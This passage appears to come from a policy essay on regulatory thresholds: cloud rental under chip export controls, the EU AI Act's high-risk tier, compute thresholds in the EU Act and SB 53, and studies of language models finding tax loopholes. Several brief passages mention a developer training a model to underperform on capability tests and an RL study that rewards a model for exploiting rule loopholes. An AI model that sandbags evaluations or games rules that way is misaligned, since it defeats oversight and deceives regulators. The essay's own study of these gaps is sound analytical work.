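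Some opponents of restrictions also see rental as a source of intelligence, since US agencies can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. This argument is stronger for rental from data centres in the United States, such as those in Virginia, than from those in Malaysia. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because the US government finds it harder to watch them there.

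Tan also mentions the argument that individual rentals are too small to matter much, and says INF Tech's 2,300 chips were orders of magnitude fewer than it would need to train a new frontier model. That seems too dismissive, since DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch with fewer chips, each with less than half the TPP of a B200. Leading models in 2026 may need considerably more, but Tencent's deal was more than six times the size of INF Tech's.

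The economic objection is stronger. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. If operators lose those customers, they may buy fewer American chips, and chip sales help pay for Nvidia's research. Nvidia says that export controls have already made it give up the Chinese market to foreign competitors and that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Chinese chipmakers had too few chips to export in 2026 to replace Nvidia quickly, but the danger will grow as they produce more.

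China could also retaliate. When the United States extended some export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many other products. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan argues that the United States can use cloud controls only once and should perhaps save them for a time when Chinese AI looks more threatening. BIS has kept some of that leverage by choosing case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, since it can approve more or fewer rentals without writing another rule.

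## The EU AI Act's high-risk category

Under the chip rules, a product's tier depends mostly on numbers, and the customer's purpose matters only in exceptions such as the one for recommender systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, the tier of most AI systems depends instead on what the system is for. The same language model can be unregulated when it summarises meeting minutes and closely regulated when it scores job applicants.

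The high-risk category has no threshold for a company to stay below. But the company writes its product's description and decides whether to sell the product as one system or several, so relabelling and splitting are the obvious ways to move it to a lower tier.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. There is therefore no record of how companies respond to the high-risk category, whereas there is one of how banks and chipmakers responded to their thresholds. The Act and the official guidance show only what companies would gain from a lower tier and which safeguards make it harder to move there.

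### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) draws the Act's tiers as a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top, and since 2 December 2026 they have included generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems come next, followed by systems that only have to meet transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated images. The Act leaves everything else unregulated. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs have a separate chapter, whose strictest rules start at 10^25 operations of training compute.

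High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements in areas such as risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before they go on sale. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, is responsible for ensuring this. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, also have duties.

A system can enter this tier through product safety law. It must be a product covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the medical devices regulation, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI software that controls the dose from an infusion pump would probably qualify.

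*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component because the old one was too unclear for providers to apply. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only add convenience or improve performance have no safety function. A manufacturer would not avoid the definition by calling a safety feature a convenience if the feature's failure would endanger people.

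The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Only the specific uses on the list count. An AI tool that books office desks is loosely related to employment, but it is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that human involvement does not change what a system is for. A provider cannot move a CV-scoring tool down a tier just by requiring a recruiter to approve each score.

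The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses to it, which gives it some protection against drift.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list have little or no influence on decisions. An interview scheduler, for example, is used in recruitment but does not affect who gets the job. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts such systems from the high-risk tier if they meet any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

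| Condition | Would qualify | Would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking whether officials' past benefit decisions were consistent | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
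| A task that prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official needs | Recommending a decision in the case |

The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, describes these as cases where a system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Commission treats the conditions as decisive, with no separate assessment of the system's risk. The kind of task is therefore a proxy for the risk. The Commission also wants each condition read narrowly, because the exemption is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

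A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. The rule can exclude a system whose main task would otherwise qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies, which could meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters who made those decisions by evaluating their personal characteristics.

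This bar is probably the exemption's best protection against relabelling in recruitment. A vendor can call scoring applicants a "preparatory task", but it would struggle to show that the software does this without evaluating anything about them.

### Who decides, and who can check

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk category. Before selling the system, the provider must write down what it is for, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this document. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

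The 2026 regulation kept both duties but shortened the database entry. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. A journalist or job applicant who looks up a system can see, for example, that its provider claims it performs a narrow procedural task, but not the reasons for that claim.

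Providers of Annex III systems probably have nothing to register until December 2027, because registration depends on the classification rules, which the EU has postponed. The article on registration has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement doesn't cover its part of the chapter.

Authorities can check a provider's classification, order it to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalise it if it misclassified the system to get around them, but they first need to notice the system. Only providers who accept that their system is on the Annex III list and then claim the exemption have to document and register it. If a provider concludes that its system is not on the list, authorities get no record of it. The Commission's draft treats several employment tools as off the list, including one that helps candidates tailor their CVs and another that checks job adverts for discriminatory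 wording. Both decisions seem sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid attention would do better to argue that its product is off the list than to claim an exemption.

The exemption also creates a notch. If a system qualifies, its provider and deployers are free of all the high-risk duties and only one document and one database entry are required, whereas a system that narrowly misses must meet every requirement. Because the exemption has no numerical threshold, regulators will not be able to look for bunching as economists did with banks. The nearest equivalent may be many database entries that describe very different products in the same few phrases.

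### What a provider says its system is for

A system's tier under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. A company could therefore sell a tool for ranking candidates and add a line to its terms of service forbidding customers from using the tool for recruitment.

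Under the general principles of the European Commission's draft, a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning in effect promote the high-risk use. The Commission will also treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule those uses out, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. BIS takes a similar approach to gaming chips.

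The provider still writes nearly all the evidence of a system's intended purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a "document assistant" and never mentions recruitment in its brochures, demonstrations or contracts, but some customers use it to rank job applicants. Under the Act, this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose, so the vendor may stay in the lower tier.

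Responsibility could then move to the customer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That closes the gap legally, but an employer knows much less than the vendor about how the system works and may not realise it has taken on these duties. Paz predicted that companies would respond to AI rules by pushing risk on to their customers, and this would be a legal way to do so.

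### A hiring tool in three modules

Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for nursing jobs and can interview 20 people. It buys a hiring tool with three modules. The search module files the contents of each CV under fixed headings and returns the 150 applicants who match the recruiters' criteria. The ranking module scores those 150 and lists them from best to worst. The drafting module writes a short summary of each of the top 40, and the recruiters use the summaries to choose 20 people to interview.

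Assessed separately, the modules fall in different tiers. The European Commission treats software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search as exempt, but treats a tool that searches job sites and CV databases against recruiters' criteria and produces a shortlist as high-risk. The search module does some of both, and its vendor would naturally emphasise that it organises CVs.

The ranking module is high-risk however its vendor describes it, because it scores job applicants, a use listed in Annex III, and profiles them.

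Whether the drafting module is high-risk depends on what it writes. Software that shows an applicant's employment history unaltered may not be on the list of high-risk uses. But a summary that presents some applicants as strong and others as weak is an evaluation, and a system that evaluates individual cases cannot count as preparatory.

The vendor could claim that two of its three modules are exempt and accept the high-risk duties only for the ranking module. A bolder vendor would drop the ranking module and have the search module return its results "sorted by relevance". No part of the product would then have ranking as its stated purpose, but recruiters would still start reading at the top of the list.

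Under the Commission's draft, however, several AI systems count as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the whole configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The hospital's software leaves out 360 applicants before a recruiter has read anything about them, 250 at the search stage and 110 at the ranking stage. The summaries then shape the choice among the remaining 40. All three modules are therefore part of one high-risk system, and they would still be if the ranking were merged into the search results.

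A function can stay outside the high-risk tier even when it is packaged with a high-risk one. Interview scheduling in a hiring tool, for example, can qualify if it is separable from the high-risk functions and is not used to select candidates.

| Module | On its own | In the hospital's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Arguably exempt if it mainly files CVs | High-risk |
| Ranking | High-risk | High-risk |
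| Drafting | Arguably outside the tier if it only restates CVs | High-risk |
| Interview scheduling | Exempt | Exempt if separable |

This is an aggregation rule, like the one for cash deposits, but it groups parts by the decision they affect, so it needs no time window. An authority also does not have to show that the vendor split the product to avoid the rules, whereas the crime of structuring depends on the depositor's purpose.

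The rule addresses Paz's scenario of a hiring system whose components each pass an audit. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons says that the draft "effectively closes potential avenues for fragmentation". That is right for a vendor that sells all the modules together, but the outcome is less clear if the hospital buys the search, ranking and drafting modules from three different companies. Each vendor's documents would describe only its own product. The company that sells the ranking module would have to comply anyway, but if the ranking were hidden in the search results, perhaps no vendor would accept that it had sold a high-risk system. The combined purpose would come only from how the hospital had connected the products. The hospital might then count as the provider under Article 25, on which the Commission is preparing separate guidelines.

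The passage on split systems also appears only in the draft's part on Annex III, not in the general principles, so it is unclear whether the Commission would treat the parts of a medical device the same way.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

The Commission extends the rule on split systems to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. An agent can divide a task by itself. For example, it might search a mailbox for CVs with one tool, compare them in a spreadsheet with another and then write to the applicants, even though nobody designed those steps as modules of a hiring system.

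But the rule applies only if the linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and an agent's purpose is hard to fix in advance. An office agent might book train tickets in the morning, and in the afternoon a manager might send it 60 job applications and ask which five people to interview. The agent is now doing high-risk work, but the purpose came from the manager's request, months after the provider had to classify the product. Adding the steps together works for a task that has been divided up, but not for one that nobody intended when the system went on sale.

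Under the draft, the agent's provider has two main choices. If it advertises the agent as able to do any office work, high-risk uses count as intended uses, and the provider has to meet the full requirements even for customers who only book trains. Or it can consistently rule out recruitment, credit decisions and the other listed uses in everything it publishes. Many providers will presumably do this because it costs less. The exclusion will then have a practical effect only if the agent declines the manager's request or the employer notices that it has changed the agent's purpose.

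A provider could also build the exclusion into the product, for example by having the agent refuse to compare applicants. This would be better evidence of the provider's intentions than a sentence in a contract. Under the draft, the provider's materials should set clear and coherent limits, but the passage on disclaimers does not require a technical barrier.

### How much weight the draft carries

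The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the final guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in its article *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

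Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The article that creates the exemption refers to "an AI system" and does not mention split systems. A vendor could therefore argue in court that each of its modules is a system and that the Commission has added a rule the legislators did not write. The argument looks weak for modules sold together, because the vendor's sales materials would show a combined purpose, but it would be stronger for products that a customer had connected.

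Secure Privacy expects authorities to use the guidelines as their starting point anyway, so a company that departs from them would need to document its reasons. Secure Privacy has an interest in making compliance sound demanding, but this seems to be how official guidance usually works.

### The argument over self-assessment

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no exemption like the one in Article 6(3). While legislators were negotiating the exemption in 2023, Amnesty International and other civil society groups called it a loophole, because the company that benefits from the lower tier decides whether its system belongs there. Defenders say the exemption spares harmless tools. Without it, software that acknowledges job applications would face much the same requirements as software that rejects them.

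Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Harmless tools are a good reason to have an exemption, but not to let providers decide whether they qualify for it. A compromise would be to make providers notify an authority and wait a fixed period before selling, as exporters of some chips must do with BIS. The authority could then object before anyone used the system, but it would need enough staff to read the notices, and European countries have been slow to set up their AI authorities at all.

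Critics would worry less about self-assessment if the tiers were easy to tell apart. In 2023, the German institute appliedAI took 106 AI systems used by companies and tried to classify them under the draft law. It judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not tell for the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates the final exemption and the Commission's examples, and those examples probably settle many of the unclear cases. But the EU's decision to rewrite the definition of a safety component in 2026 suggests that some systems remained hard to classify.

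The Commission's own draft contains mistakes. For example, it exempts the CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. This doesn't change the result, since meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, but a provider doing its own assessment may find the conditions just as hard to tell apart.

Unclear boundaries help companies that misclassify a system by mistake, and they also give dishonest companies an excuse. An authority can order either kind to comply without proving bad faith. But the draft describes penalties for providers that misclassify a system to circumvent the rules, and that intent will be hard to prove if an impartial expert could not have identified the right tier. A company that picks the lower tier in a doubtful case may therefore risk little more than having to comply later.

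### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without the standards, providers would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

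The delay also gives companies more time to use the Act's exception for existing products. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation, this exception covers the whole type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches the same tool a day later has to meet all of them. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the launch date.

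This is a notch in time, and it may be the easiest part of the Act to exploit. Slemrod thought that taxpayers change the timing of transactions more readily than anything else, and a vendor can bring a launch forward by a few weeks without redesigning or relabeling its product. A rush of new hiring and credit-scoring tools in the autumn of 2027 would be the first measurable sign that companies were responding to the high-risk tier.

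AI products change often, so many vendors may lose this protection quickly. But vendors will decide themselves, at least at first, whether a change is significant. A vendor could describe moving to a new underlying model as routine maintenance. It could also put off real improvements, including ones that would make its tool fairer to applicants, because they would bring the tool under the rules.

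## Training-compute thresholds for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write code, translate a contract or explain how a virus spreads, so lawmakers can't assign it to a tier by its purpose. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

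The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued on these models describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Or it can start from the model's design, using an approximation that works for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a fragment of text), and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 still rivalled leading American models.

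### What each threshold triggers

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU, models with "systemic risk" | Also testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft |
| California, developers of models above 10^26 | A transparency report for each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
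| California, the same developers with revenue above $500 million | Also a published framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of their risk assessments |

California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to a State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

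In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the underlying test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The provider bears the burden of proof here, whereas a provider claiming the exemption for minor tasks in high-risk areas decides for itself whether it qualifies.

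The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. California has no equivalent of either procedure, so SB 53 covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and no others, regardless of how dangerous they are.

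### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest counting a change as significant if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^25 operations.

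Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold they use instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it is a third of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

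The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original provider, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Anything the original provider adds later counts as part of the same model, so the provider can't restart the compute count by training in stages. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its modification.

A third of the original model's training compute is a large amount, and a company can remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of it. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but the threshold is of little use for finding one.

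SB 53 covers even fewer developers that modify existing models. Under the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it applies only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered more because it set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

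### How fast the thresholds drift

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many standard tests into a single capability scale and used it to estimate that the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes C operations now will take C ÷ 6^t after t years. The table also gives a threefold rate, close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and other researchers.

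| Years later | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Operations needed, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the sixfold rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at that time would take only about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Two years after the signing, an equally capable model would fall below the EU threshold as well.

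The calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that test scores are a fair measure of danger. It also assumes that the gains carry over to smaller training runs, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If many real techniques are like this, the lower rows of the table overstate the drift.

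Anthropic has since reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

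If earlier Claude models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so it doesn't require one for a Claude model below that threshold, even if that model is better than every competitor's.

This looks like drift rather than gaming. A developer trying to escape the law would stop just short of the threshold, or accept a worse model to stay below it. Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and developers have reason to want cheaper training with or without a law. Anthropic would also have gained little by avoiding SB 53, since it already publishes long safety reports on its major models. But developers seldom disclose the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't check whether models bunch just below the threshold.

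A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover much more than training, but developers with growing budgets can afford more runs above 10^25. The EU's upper tier may therefore fill with models well behind the frontier, while more efficient and more capable ones stay below it.

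### Computing that the thresholds miss

Some common practices reduce the compute that counts towards a threshold, and developers have good commercial reasons for all of them.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can keep much of the large one's ability and costs less to run. The recitals of the EU AI Act count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which should include the computing the large model uses to generate examples, but they don't mention the computing used to train the large model. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

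Developers can also have a model reason for longer before it answers. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses roughly a hundred times as much compute on the question and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute stays the same, so the extra reasoning doesn't push it over either threshold.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, are easier to account for. SB 53 adds their compute to that of the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the EU counts it too. But there is a gap in coverage when a different company does the fine-tuning.

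| Computing used for | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the large model used in distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Longer reasoning when people use the model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Another company's fine-tuning | Compared with a third of the original | That company must reach 10^26 itself |

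### Compute, capability tests and company size

The case for compute is mostly practical. When the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it because they have to plan large training runs months ahead. It also helps outsiders verify the result, since a developer can't easily hide thousands of chips from the company that rents them out.

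Outsiders have more trouble with the exact number. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A threefold or fourfold error can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute is. A threshold based on them would cover an efficiently trained but dangerous model that a compute threshold misses, and it could exempt a large but harmless one. However, nobody can run the tests until training is at least partly done, and the results depend on how hard testers try to draw out what a model can do. A developer could also deliberately train its model to score low. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months, so a threshold based on one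 test would need frequent replacement.

The two measures work best in sequence, with regulators using compute to decide which models get tested and the test results to decide how closely to watch them. The EU's presumption already allows something like this, but drift weakens the first step, because a model that stays below the compute threshold may never be tested. The Commission's power to designate such models helps only if it notices them.

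A law can cover a whole company instead of individual models, based on its revenue, research spending or total computing. This has become more attractive as training has become more efficient. A company spending billions of dollars on AI is easy to find, and it can't leave the upper tier by training one model with less computing. The law could also cover models that the company uses internally and never sells.

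Under SB 53, a developer faces the heaviest duties only if it exceeds both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold, just as a chip had to meet both conditions under the 2022 export rule. Revenue is a poor proxy for a young company's ability to build dangerous models, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the threshold, so a company cannot stay below it by splitting off its research lab.

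*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Governor Newsom's request, considered general company-level thresholds undesirable and preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. That view was reasonable in June 2025 but is harder to defend if frontier models no longer need 10^26 operations to train. A company-level threshold would still miss a small developer that fine-tunes a powerful open model, however. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

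### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between compute and capability tests. A language model starts by learning to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51. Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, so efficiency gains wouldn't weaken a loss limit as they weaken a compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI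 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the AI evaluator METR who calls a loss limit "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a private set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The capability of models below a fixed compute threshold may therefore have started rising faster too. But larger training runs would also lower the loss, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from more efficient training.

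Pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan points out, and that stage now accounts for much of what models can do. To compare losses, developers would also need to test their models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game a loss limit. They suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. This kind of redesign would be much harder under a compute threshold. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow development.

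### Which way to move the thresholds

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, only the Legislature can change SB 53's definitions, though the Department of Technology must review them every year, with its first report due by January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update them.

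A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as developers use more computing, but one meant to cover any model that could help kill 50 people should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold rate, California's threshold would have to drop below 10^23 within four years, which would bring in many small developers and university groups. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm done, but directs the department to focus its definitions on frontier developers. The department's recommendations could therefore keep the law current with the frontier but leave out older capabilities that now take much less computing to achieve.

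In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. That choice will matter more if the duties grow. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, and LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom also wants a way to stop dangerous releases. If California attached such powers to the present threshold, a developer that crossed 10^26 operations would face far more than paperwork, so it would have a much stronger reason to stay just below.

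## Language models searching tax law for unintended gaps

Tax law is much more complex than a compute threshold, which gives a developer only one number to watch. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) puts the US tax code at about 1.7 million words and Treasury regulations at another 11 million. These rules sort income and transactions into categories, and a taxpayer may owe little or no tax on a transaction in the right category.

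Many gaps arise because provisions that make sense separately combine in ways nobody foresaw. In 1974 the IRS ruled that shares a company received in a certain kind of exchange had a starting value of zero for tax purposes. That normally hurts the taxpayer, because it makes the taxable gain larger when the company sells the shares. But a separate rule used the same value to calculate tax on money that American companies brought home from foreign subsidiaries. The accounting firm PwC designed a transaction in which it argued that this value was zero, so no tax was due. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

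Tax law has too many provisions for a lawyer to compare every pair, but a computer can compare far more of them. Tax law is also convenient for testing this kind of search because, in the words of Blair-Stanek and colleagues, it "boils down to a concrete number", the money owed.

### Checking, completing and inventing strategies

The same three researchers tested language models in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They reconstructed 36 past American tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of transactions it treats as abusive. Each reconstruction took a tax lawyer at least nine hours. The researchers have published only five of the 36, so that advisers can't use the collection to build new schemes.

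In the first task, the models checked each strategy by reading the law, the facts and the strategy's steps, then judging whether it was "correct" or at least "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable basis in law. The researchers also wrote a version of each strategy with one step replaced so that the strategy clearly failed.

| Strategies accepted, out of 36 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
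|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, judged viable | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Faulty, judged viable | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Faulty, judged correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

An expert would have rejected every faulty version, so the models were much too willing to agree. The researchers kept rewriting the faulty steps until the three stronger models stopped calling them correct, so the three zeros are not evidence of skill.

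The second task was to supply the one step missing from a strategy. The best result was an exact match on slightly more than half of 144 steps.

For the third task, inventing a whole strategy, the researchers used two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude's would work. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, as the researchers found no earlier trace of it in court decisions or IRS documents. It would give one taxpayer most of a loss while other people took most of the matching gain.

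*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) revises an earlier, more favorable view of the strategy. It calls the strategy "probably a loser in court" and says taxpayers would probably have to report it to the IRS, but still considers it a wake-up call. This is compatible with the expert's top grade because the grade depended on the legal texts in the prompt, while a court can also apply other doctrines.

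The prompt also made the task much easier by supplying edited extracts of the provisions that a known strategy relied on, so the model had to combine them but did not have to find them among 13 million words. The test therefore shows some ability to invent strategies but provides little evidence about searching the whole tax code. However, developers have since released much stronger models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with them.

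Researchers have also tried translating tax law into computer code that a program can search for avoidance schemes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles built a prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025). The translation takes a lot of work, which language models may reduce. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o alone detected a known inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three prompting methods, and a language model paired with a logic program did better.

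### Finding loopholes without being asked

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rules. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and international tax, as they stood before anyone closed certain known loopholes. A small open model, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans for doing well under each set. A simulator scored the plans, and training rewarded higher scores. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a rule to close it.

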